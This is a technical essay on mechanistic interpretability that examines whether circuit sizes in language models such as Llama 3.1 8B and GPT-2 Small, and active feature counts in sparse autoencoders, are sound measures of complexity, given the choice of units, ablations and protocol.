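An MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B takes 4,096 numbers from the residual stream and computes 14,336 neuron activations from them. A final matrix combines these activations into 4,096 outputs. The outputs depend only on the activations, so an analyst can describe what the block does for a task using either the activations or the outputs as units.

With IG, the circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of outputs, although the model has more than three times as many activations as outputs. Arora and colleagues also tested SAE features, which gave somewhat smaller circuits than the activations did. With RelP, neuron activations gave circuits about as small as SAE features did. About 200 neurons, counted once per token position, reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. A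 smaller circuit may exist, so 200 is an upper bound. The hundredfold difference between activations and outputs also appeared in Gemma-2-2B, where the width of the SAE dictionary made little difference to circuit size.

The circuit has 200 neurons but far more edges. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80 percent faithfulness. The count of 200 also excludes the attention heads, which all keep running while the analyst ablates neurons.

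### Why mixing makes a sparse mechanism look dense

Arora and colleagues suggest that activations give smaller circuits because they form a privileged basis. A basis is the set of axes along which one reads off the numbers in a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains what can single out one basis. In a network with two linear layers, f(x) = xW₁W₂, one can insert any rotation O and its inverse without affecting the output:

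xW₁W₂ = (xW₁O)(O⁻¹W₂)

All the numbers between the layers change, but the function doesn't, so no set of axes is special.

A nonlinearity that acts on each number separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1). If (−1, 1) is first rotated by 45 degrees to (−1.41, 0), ReLU turns it into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0). The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU acts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes privileged, because they can make features more likely to line up with single neurons during training. It gives MLP neurons as an example, and the residual stream as a case with no reason to expect special axes.

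Activations come straight after the nonlinearity, and one more matrix turns them into outputs. If a single neuron carries the information "the subject is plural", that information takes one unit in activations. The matrix spreads the signal over the output channels, and if all 4,096 receive equal shares, keeping half of the signal takes 2,048 of them. Those channels also carry contributions from the other 14,335 neurons.

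The attribution scores fit this account. Arora and colleagues found that the scores of activations were more spread out, with more extreme values, so the top few units accounted for more of the total effect. They present the explanation as a hypothesis, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation because the matrix also reduces 14,336 numbers to 4,096. A cleaner test would rotate the activations themselves and count again.

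### Did small circuits need learned features?

Before this result, the usual view was that small circuits required SAE features. Marks and colleagues had provided strong evidence for it on the same agreement task. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes built from SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. (These are averages over the templates. One circuit for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.)

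The comparison depended on what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the word for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not it came directly after a nonlinearity. They trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and compared the features with the coordinates of those vectors. They did not include MLP activations, where Arora and colleagues found small circuits. Both studies also let a feature circuit include the SAE's error term as a single node, which makes feature circuits look smaller than they are.

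Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the Pythia experiment with RelP, a better attribution method, using the same SAEs and the same kind of neuron. They again needed about 100 features for most of the behaviour and about 1,500 neurons for half of it. The choice of unit therefore seems to matter more than the method used to rank the units. But Pythia-70M is much smaller and older than Llama 3.1 8B, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the multiplying neurons of newer models may make activations sparser. Counting MLP activations in Pythia-70M would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

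The older view is still common. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) motivate a new search method for SAE features by claiming that raw neurons produce dense, noisy circuits. Their main concern is that neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits hard to read. A circuit with few neurons can also have this problem.

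### Circuits for one example and circuits for a task

The 200-neuron circuits came from scores averaged over 300 sentences with the same template. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples and checked how much they had in common. The study covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions.

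Li and Subramani ran their analysis twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the nodes and once with single MLP neurons. They ranked nodes with RelP and with EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients that moves the whole input from the corrupted version to the original. In the main setting, an example's circuit was the top 10 percent of nodes, and a task's circuit was the set of nodes that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They measured reuse as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they zeroed circuits and calculated the specificity gap, which is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is zeroed minus the average drop when the circuits of the other five tasks are zeroed.

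| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap of EAP-IG and RelP circuits | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example, but zeroing the circuit that EAP-IG finds for one task damages other tasks about as much as that one. The circuits' composition helps explain why. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and an example's circuit has 24 nodes. For addition, EAP-IG filled these with an average of 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. A circuit that contains nearly every MLP block in the model is bound to recur and can't be specific to addition. Each block counts as one node, even though it holds 9,216 neurons.

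The overlap in the last row is the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the attribution method altered these circuits more than changing the task did.

Circuit size could explain why neuron reuse was low even though, in the agreement result, neurons chosen on 300 pairs worked on 40 new ones. Ten percent of the neurons in Gemma-2-2B is about 24,000. If 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's performance on a task, they would make up less than 1 percent of such a circuit, and they could appear in the circuit for every example without raising reuse much. Even the smallest circuits that Li and Subramani tried, with 1 percent of the neurons, had 2,300 to 3,500 neurons.

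Li and Subramani's ablations support this reading for most tasks. Zeroing the few neurons that recurred removed about half of the model's accuracy, beyond the loss from zeroing the same number of random neurons. Indirect object identification is an exception. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the 256 SAE features that recurred on this task left accuracy at 100 percent, but zeroing each example's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that identify the name differ between examples.

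### Which of these is the size of the circuit?

For neurons in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over the six tasks, the results allow at least five answers.

| Neurons included | Number |
|---|---|
| Those in one example's circuit | about 24,000 |
| Those in any example's circuit | more than 45,000 |
| Those in at least half of the example circuits | 2,242 |
| Those in at least three-quarters | roughly 220 to 450 |
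| Those in every example's circuit | almost none |

The top row follows from Li and Subramani's choice of 10 percent. The second row is a lower bound derived from their figures. At most 2,242 of the 24,000 neurons in an example's circuit can be ones that recur in at least half of the examples. The other 21,700 or so must each appear in fewer than half, so there must be more than 43,000 such neurons across all the examples. The fourth row assumes that Gemma-2-2B matches the five-model average, in which raising the threshold from half to three-quarters shrank neuron circuits by a factor of 5 to 10.

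The circuit for one example is what the network uses on that input. The union is closer to what training had to build, since the network has to store everything that any example needs, so it is more relevant to simplicity bias. But the union keeps growing as the analyst adds examples, and much of it may be noise because the top 10 percent of nodes are always included. The common core depends on the threshold, and for indirect object identification it misses the part that finds the answer. Li and Subramani fixed the share of nodes rather than the level of error, so none of the five numbers is the circuit size needed to stay within a given error.

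The comparison with SAE features has a similar problem. For Gemma-2-2B, a task's feature circuit had 226 features on average, about a tenth of the number of neurons in the neuron circuit, and zeroing it did about as much damage. However, each example's feature circuit contained only about 1,100 to 3,100 features, because it was the top 10 percent of just those features that received a score. This selection rule made the neuron circuits of single examples 8 to 22 times larger. The tenfold difference doesn't contradict the finding that neurons and features give equally small circuits, since that finding compared circuits at the same faithfulness, while this comparison used a fixed percentage.

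### Are some units better justified than others?

A defender of counting could dismiss the disagreement between these units by arguing that some units are better than others, but would need a reason for preferring them that doesn't depend on the counts. Choosing the units that give the smallest circuit would be circular, because a measure of complexity should allow for the possibility that a mechanism is complex.

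A privileged basis is such a reason, since it comes from the architecture. It favours MLP activations over MLP outputs, the pair with the largest discrepancy in the agreement experiment. SAE features also have a nonlinearity, but it belongs to the SAE, not the model. The criterion is weaker than it looks, though. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that features often fail to line up with neurons even in a privileged basis. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that the neurons of independently trained image networks did not line up with each other. Rotating a layer's activations did damage that retraining could not repair, so each network depended on its own axes, but those axes differed between networks. A neuron count therefore depends partly on the training run.

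A basis can also be privileged to different degrees. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the residual streams of 12 language models, where the architecture gives little reason to expect special axes. They matched each axis in one model to the most similar axis in another, then rotated the axes at random and matched them again. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. This small gap appeared in every pair of models, so the original axes are not arbitrary. But they are not the natural units either, because the best rotation the researchers could find did far better. In a separate test on models of up to 410 million parameters, the gap was close to zero before training and grew during it, so the architecture alone is not enough to tell how privileged a basis is.

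Reconstruction error is a simpler criterion, and it gives a good reason to prefer neurons to SAE features. Neurons are part of the model, while SAE features only approximate its activations. The SAEs that Li and Subramani used left between 6 percent (in the first layer) and 53 percent (in layer 22) of the variance unexplained. But like neurons, MLP outputs, attention heads and whole MLP blocks have no reconstruction error, so the criterion doesn't help in choosing between 24 blocks and 200 neurons.

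The remaining criterion is causal effect, and single neurons can meet it convincingly. Arora and colleagues put 50 questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Scaling one neuron in layer 23 up or down switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. But large units meet this criterion even more easily, because an MLP block contains every neuron that matters in its layer. Causal effect favours smaller units only when combined with specificity, and specificity may be the wrong requirement. Li and Subramani point out that models may reuse general-purpose machinery across tasks, in which case a shared part is still part of the mechanism. Excluding the shared parts doesn't isolate a task's own mechanism either. When Li and Subramani zeroed the heads and blocks that only one of two tasks used, other tasks suffered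 at least about as much damage as the task that used them, except in the case of addition.

MLP neurons meet all three criteria better than the alternatives, so the count of 200 is a better supported description of the model than a count of output channels or blocks. The criteria don't identify a comparable unit for attention, which has to move the information that "secretaries" is plural past "near the cars" to the position where the model predicts the verb.

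## One GPT-2 circuit under thousands of analysis settings

After choosing the units, an analyst still has many smaller choices to make, such as what value replaces an ablated activation and how much error to accept. Researchers have varied these choices most thoroughly for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, the task on which Edge Pruning found its smaller circuits. In one experiment that kept the model, task and units fixed, circuit size ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges.

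### The circuit found by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference is 3.56 logits.

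Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found that 26 of the 144 attention heads produce most of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Others carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Two other heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which makes the model less confident in the right answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced all heads outside the 26 with their averages over sentences containing three different names, 87 percent of the logit difference remained. They left the MLP blocks running and did not count them as part of the circuit, although the model can't do the task without them.

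Eight of the 26 heads are backups that normally contribute little. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the backups took over and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the two opposing heads and three others, was about as faithful as the full 26. Niels and Iván note that one can argue for or against including backup heads. The hand-found circuit therefore has at least two defensible sizes, since the backups belong in a count of what training built but hardly in a count of what the network uses on an ordinary sentence.

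### How algorithms choose edges

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts the hand-found circuit as 1,041 edges and tries to recover it automatically with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC works back from the output towards the input, removing each edge in turn by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted sentence. After each removal, it measures the KL divergence, which is how far the circuit's next-word probabilities are from the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge out. On a different task, continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

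The threshold τ limits the error added by each removal, but not the total error. A thousand removals that each add slightly less than τ could produce a total error of almost 1,000τ, so the size of an ACDC circuit isn't its size at a fixed tolerance for total error. Circuit size is also sensitive to τ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of 2 to 3, but had little effect on how well circuits transferred between types of input.

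Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed a faster method, edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient estimate from the previous section to edges and keeps the k edges with the highest scores. In a small model where Syed and colleagues could check the estimates, the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the effects of actually patching the edges. Even so, the method matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on most of the tasks they tried. But the analyst chooses k, so getting a circuit size from the ranking requires a rule for where to cut it off.

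### How ablation changes the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the hand-found IOI circuit with other ablations. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness score, and in one version the median was well above 100 percent. The score fell when they used activations from single corrupted sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores below zero. If Wang and colleagues had used one of these methods, they might have kept different edges.

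The faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by 4 logits on one sentence and 1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. Dividing the averages gives a faithfulness of 100 percent, while averaging the two ratios, 75 and 200 percent, gives 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

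They explain the effect of the ablation value with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the characters' positions. These are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's activation with its value from another input changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so under zero-ablation the circuit must include the edge. In the IOI task, replacing activations with averages preserves the information that a name should come next, while zero-ablation can remove it, in which case the circuit must also supply that information.

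Circuits found with zero ablation also tend to be larger. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the IOI task with both kinds of ablation at the same value of τ. The circuits averaged 353 edges with values from corrupted sentences and 2,195 with zeros, at accuracies of 91 and 88 percent respectively. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines an optimal circuit only when the analyst also specifies the ablation and the metric. On this view, the sixfold difference arises partly because the two ablations define different tasks, so there needn't be one correct size.

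### A thousandfold range of sizes

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven analysis choices to see whether two competent auditors would give the same explanation of a model. The choices were the edge-scoring method, the ablation, the corrupted input, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. All were applied to the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, using the same graph of 32,491 edges. A threshold rule then selected a circuit size for 7,561 combinations and no circuit for the rest.

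| Circuit size in edges | Number of settings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 33% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 19% |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1,553 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 27% |

The median circuit had 200 edges, but 60 percent of the circuits were at one end of the size range or the other. To find out why, Mahale split the variance in the logarithm of circuit size among the analyst's choices. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 edges to 100 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The interaction between the ablation and the corrupted input accounted for 78.8 percent of the variance. The ablation alone accounted for 4.4 percent, the threshold for 4.1 percent and the metric for 0.7 percent, and 11.5 percent was left over.

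An interaction means that the effect of one choice depends on another. In this invented example, circuit size depends on two kinds of ablation and two kinds of corrupted input:

| | Corrupted input 1 | Corrupted input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation A | 10 edges | 10,000 edges |
| Ablation B | 10,000 edges | 10 edges |

Average circuit size is the same for both ablations and for both inputs, so the size can be predicted exactly from the two choices together but not at all from either one alone. The interaction therefore accounts for all of the variance. Mahale's result is close to this extreme. An analyst who reports the ablation but not how the corrupted sentences were made omits most of what determines the size.

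The circuits in this thousandfold range differ greatly in accuracy, though. Accuracy rose from 51 percent at the low end to 95 percent at the high end, and 51 percent is about what guessing between the two names would give. Many of the 10-edge circuits therefore barely do the task. They could still pass some of Mahale's tests, because one metric, comprehensiveness, measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed, and a few edges can be necessary for a task without being able to do it alone.

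Over half of the accepted circuits come from settings that use comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics. The threshold rule rejected only 0.3 percent of those settings, compared with 63 percent for KL divergence, 68 percent for logit difference and 78 percent for sufficiency, which tests the circuit by itself. Overall, it rejected 52.3 percent of settings, and the table can't show what circuit sizes these would have needed. The experiment covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m but has not yet done so.

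### Different circuits can have the same size

The circuits in Mahale's experiment differ in which edges they contain as well as how many. The median pair shared only 4 percent of their combined edges. Some of this low overlap follows from size alone, since a 10-edge circuit can't share more than 0.1 percent with a 10,000-edge one. But researchers have also found very different circuits of similar size.

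In networks small enough for an exhaustive search, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted every circuit that reproduces the behaviour without error. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, had 85 such circuits. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers had 3,209. These totals include circuits with superfluous parts, so they aren't counts of minimal circuits.

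Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits in GPT-2 Small with a search that penalised reusing edges from a circuit already found. They obtained two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges across the two. Removing either circuit left the rest of the model at about 46 percent accuracy, even though it still contained over 90 percent of the other circuit's edges. Neither circuit therefore works as an independent backup for the other, either because both need the few edges they share or because the other remaining edges interfere.

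The non-overlapping groups of neurons that Yavuz found were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead in the model's output. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* argues that preferring the sparsest circuit won't single out one explanation, and asks why anyone should dismiss an explanation because it has one more node. That is a good objection to treating the smallest circuit as the explanation, but a measure of complexity doesn't require a unique circuit. Someone walking three blocks east and two blocks north can choose among ten shortest routes, all five blocks long. Similarly, many different circuits can share the same minimum size, so non-uniqueness alone doesn't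 refute the measure.

### What would refute the measure?

A more serious problem would be a network with two equally faithful circuits, one of 50 edges and one of 500, if no method could shrink either circuit. There would still be a minimum circuit size, but it would describe only the smaller mechanism, and the network might rely mostly on the larger one. The six-node XOR network from the first section is a small example, with one circuit of a single node and another of two nodes that work only together.

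Nobody has established such a case in a language model, partly because it is hard to prove that a large circuit can't shrink. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits differ in size by only 11 percent, and neither is known to be minimal. A practical test would be to run several search methods on each circuit until none could remove anything more, then compare the sizes at the same error. If the sizes converged, that would support circuit size as a measure. If they stayed far apart, the mechanism would have no single size, even with the model, task and protocol fixed.

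Two circuits with the same average score can succeed on different sentences, in which case they don't reproduce the same behaviour. "Equally faithful" would therefore need to mean more than equal average scores. Mahale compared which sentences each pair of circuits got right. They agreed on 60 percent of sentences, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracies (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

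The opposite danger is that the minimum is too small to be informative. Chen and colleagues kept the 11 edges that recurred across many of their IOI circuits, which together gave over 90 percent accuracy. They then searched exhaustively within those edges and found that three were enough for 86.7 percent. Under the same zero-ablation, ACDC's circuits had over 700 times as many edges and almost the same accuracy. The comparison slightly disadvantages ACDC, which is designed to preserve all the next-word probabilities and not just the order of two names.

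The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head, and from the head to the output. Wang and colleagues identified this head as one of two that lower the scores of the names they attend to. Nothing in the circuit feeds the head's queries or keys, so the circuit can't control where it attends. The head probably averages over the whole sentence and lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method quite different from the one Wang and colleagues described.

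These edges do matter to the full model. Its accuracy stays above 99 percent without any one of them but falls to about 32 percent without any two. Still, a circuit that works when almost everything else is set to zero may not be how the model normally does the task. A reader's comment on Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suggests that when a search can ablate many nodes at once, it can choose ones whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result from a very small circuit.

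### Can a fixed protocol make sizes comparable?

A defender of counting could reply that discovered circuits are not arbitrary. Mahale compared them with random sets of edges of the same size, measuring how often two circuits led to different statements about the model, mainly about whether early, middle or late layers were responsible for the behavior. With size held fixed, the statements differed in 27 percent of pairs of discovered circuits and 42 percent of random pairs. Discovered circuits were clearly more consistent at sizes up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges the random sets were more consistent, but only because a large random set touches nearly every component and so always leads to the same statement.

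This is good evidence that circuit discovery finds real structure, but it is evidence about where a circuit is. It can't support using size as a measure of complexity, because the comparison holds size fixed.

A better defence is to fix the whole protocol. If most of the variation comes from the ablation and the corrupted input, analysts can agree on both and compare tasks within one model. Mahale's figures suggest that this would help a lot. The accepted sizes have a standard deviation of about 1.29 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 19. If only the leftover 11.5 percent of the variance remained, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.44, a factor of 2.7. This estimate is rough, and a complete protocol might do better, since some of the leftover variance may come from other combinations of settings. But it suggests that a twofold difference between two tasks would mean little.

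Chen and colleagues applied several searches to more than one task in GPT-2 Small, which allows a more direct check. In the docstring task, the model has to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

| Search method | Edges for IOI | Edges for docstring | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, removed edges set to zero | 987 | 1,101 | 1.1 |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the task | 320 | 1,749 | 5.5 |
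| Edge Pruning, scored on all next-word probabilities | 499 | 3,428 | 6.9 |

All three searches find a larger circuit for the docstring task, so the order is the same across protocols, but the ratio changes. The ratios are also hard to interpret because accuracy varies between the rows, from 88 to nearly 100 percent. Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP on nine tasks, with and without the penalty for reusing edges. The two versions ranked the tasks by circuit size in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 by my calculation, even though the 20 circuits for each task had almost no edges in common. This is the best evidence here that size can be stable even when the edges differ, although the two versions are very similar methods.

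The choice of prompts is also part of the protocol. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample and recommend repeating the search on resampled data to see how much the circuit changes. They found that small changes in the prompts or settings could give very different circuits. Changing the type of prompt can change the circuit more than resampling does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of them. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the analyst's settings and reports how often each edge appears. This separates a stable core from edges that appear only under some settings, though the size of the core still depends on which settings are included.

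No protocol fully solves the problem of comparing circuits across tasks. Researchers have to write corrupted inputs separately for each task, and these inputs determine how much of the computation the circuit has to do. For the IOI task, the corrupted sentences change the names but keep the grammar, so the circuit doesn't have to process the grammar. For subject–verb agreement, they change only the number of the subject. These two changes don't obviously remove equal amounts of information, so a larger circuit for one task could simply mean that its corrupted inputs remove more. Zero-ablation treats every task alike, but it also removes signals that the rest of the network relies on.

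Comparisons of circuit size are safest between tasks whose corrupted inputs are built the same way, such as the four agreement templates in the previous section. If agreement across a relative clause needed ten times as many edges as agreement with the subject alone, and the gap persisted under several ablations and search methods, it would be reasonable to conclude that GPT-2 Small uses a larger mechanism for the relative-clause task.

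## Active features in sparse autoencoders

Counting the active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is much easier than finding a circuit, because the analyst doesn't have to choose an ablation or write corrupted inputs. However, the count is an unreliable measure of complexity. The person who trains the SAE largely decides how many features will be active, so the count doesn't directly show how much the network represents at one point.

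### How the architecture sets the count

An SAE's encoder computes the feature activations f from an activation vector x, and its decoder adds up the dictionary's directions, as before, to give the approximation x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of the matrix W_dec are the dictionary's directions, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the activations to zero. Training minimises

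loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using features, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the main variants, which differ in σ and in how they enforce sparsity.

| Architecture | Which features stay active | Count on one input |
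|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those above zero, with a penalty on the sum of activations | Varies, and falls as λ rises |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each feature, with a penalty on their number | Varies, and falls as λ rises |
| TopK | The k largest | k |
| BatchTopK | In training, the largest across a batch of inputs, k per input on average | Varies around k |

A TopK SAE with k = 60 has 60 active features whether the input is the word "the" or a line of quantum physics, so the count contains no information about the input. Similarly, the size of a circuit contains no information about the behaviour when the analyst fixes that size in advance.

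With a ReLU SAE, the number of active features depends on both the input and λ. Suppose the dictionary's directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that the loss splits into one term per feature. A feature present with strength a contributes (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is below λ/2. The SAE therefore drops every feature weaker than λ/2. Take one input with feature strengths 5, 1, 1 and 1, and another with strengths 3 and 3. At λ = 1, the first has four active features and the second has two. At λ = 4, the first has one and the second still has two, so the second input now has more active features than the first.

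### Comparing two inputs

Active feature counts are safest to compare between two inputs at the same layer of the same network, using one SAE whose number of active features can vary by input. The architecture, dictionary and λ are then the same for both counts. If a line of legal text activates 90 features and a greeting activates 30, this SAE uses more of its dictionary entries to represent the legal text.

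A higher count of active features doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents more. An SAE learns from a sample of text, and it may have a single feature for a subject that is common in the sample but use several general features to describe a rarer one. A low count can also mean that the SAE missed something. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one with 1,536 entries, including a feature for the phrase "make sure", and one with 768 entries and no such feature. The smaller SAE's squared error averaged 3.29 on inputs where the "make sure" feature was active in the larger SAE and 2.70 on other inputs.

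Most of the active features may also have little to do with the behaviour under study. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines the activation at the end of sentences from the IOI task, using an SAE with an average of 87 active features. The 20 most active features explained 95 percent of the variance, so most of the 87 added very little to the variance explained. Fifteen features that carry information about the names explained only 31 percent.

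### Splitting, absorption and larger dictionaries

Training rewards an SAE for using few features, which can change what the features mean. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that detect the first letter of a word. In one SAE they found two features for words starting with L, one for capitals and one for lower-case letters, an example of what researchers call feature splitting. Only one of them is active on a typical word, so the count for that word is still one, but an analyst who collects the features for "starts with L" over many words finds two.

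Absorption, by contrast, lowers the number of active features for a single word. An SAE with one feature for "short" and another for "starts with S" would activate both whenever "short" appears. It can activate only one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and switching the general feature off for that word.

| Word | Active features without absorption | Active features with absorption |
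|---|---|---|
| sun | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| short | "starts with S" and "short" | "short", which now includes "starts with S" |

An SAE can reconstruct the activations perfectly whether it gives a general property its own active feature or absorbs that property into a more specific feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. Ablating the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature. The model was still using the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had no separate active feature for it. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds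 of public ones.

A larger dictionary can further reduce the number of active features in this way. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. With six features, one for each colour and each shape, a blue square activates two. With nine, one for each combination, it activates one, although the network represents the same thing.

Larger dictionaries also have features for things that smaller ones miss, which raises the count. To separate the two effects, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Features that carried new information improved the reconstruction and raised the average count. Others overlapped with features already there, so the researchers swapped them for their counterparts, which lowered the count on average. In SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, all trained with the same λ, the two effects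 nearly cancelled out beyond about 3,000 entries:

| Dictionary entries | Average active features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 98,304 entries, the error fell by 40 percent while the number of active features stayed close to 43. Descriptions with about 43 active features can therefore differ in accuracy and in which features they use.

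Active feature counts would be easier to interpret if SAE features were canonical units, which Leask and colleagues define as unique, complete and atomic. The new features in larger SAEs show that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 entries. The second SAE described each direction with about four of 2,304 more basic features. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These breakdowns are partial, because the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Even so, a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. A mention of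 Einstein could thus count as one feature or as half a dozen. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several.

For a fixed dictionary, the number of active features limits how much one must store about an input to be able to tell later whether any given feature was active. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant and colleagues, 2026) proves that if at most k features are active at once, the number of bits needed for an error rate of at most ε has an upper limit proportional to k log(1/ε), however large the dictionary is. This result covers only the features that the particular SAE has.

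### Is there a correct number of active features?

Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, with no single correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a correct value exists. If they are right, that value would measure something about the network and not just reflect a setting the researcher chose.

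The first experiment used artificial data built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many of them. With an L0 of 5, every feature it learned combined a true feature with others that tended to occur alongside it or to be absent when it was present. This mixing reduces the reconstruction error, so training encourages it. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed features had an error of 2.73, while one with the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would select the one with mixed features.

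JumpReLU SAEs gave the most encouraging result for using feature counts. Their L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ, which the researcher chooses.

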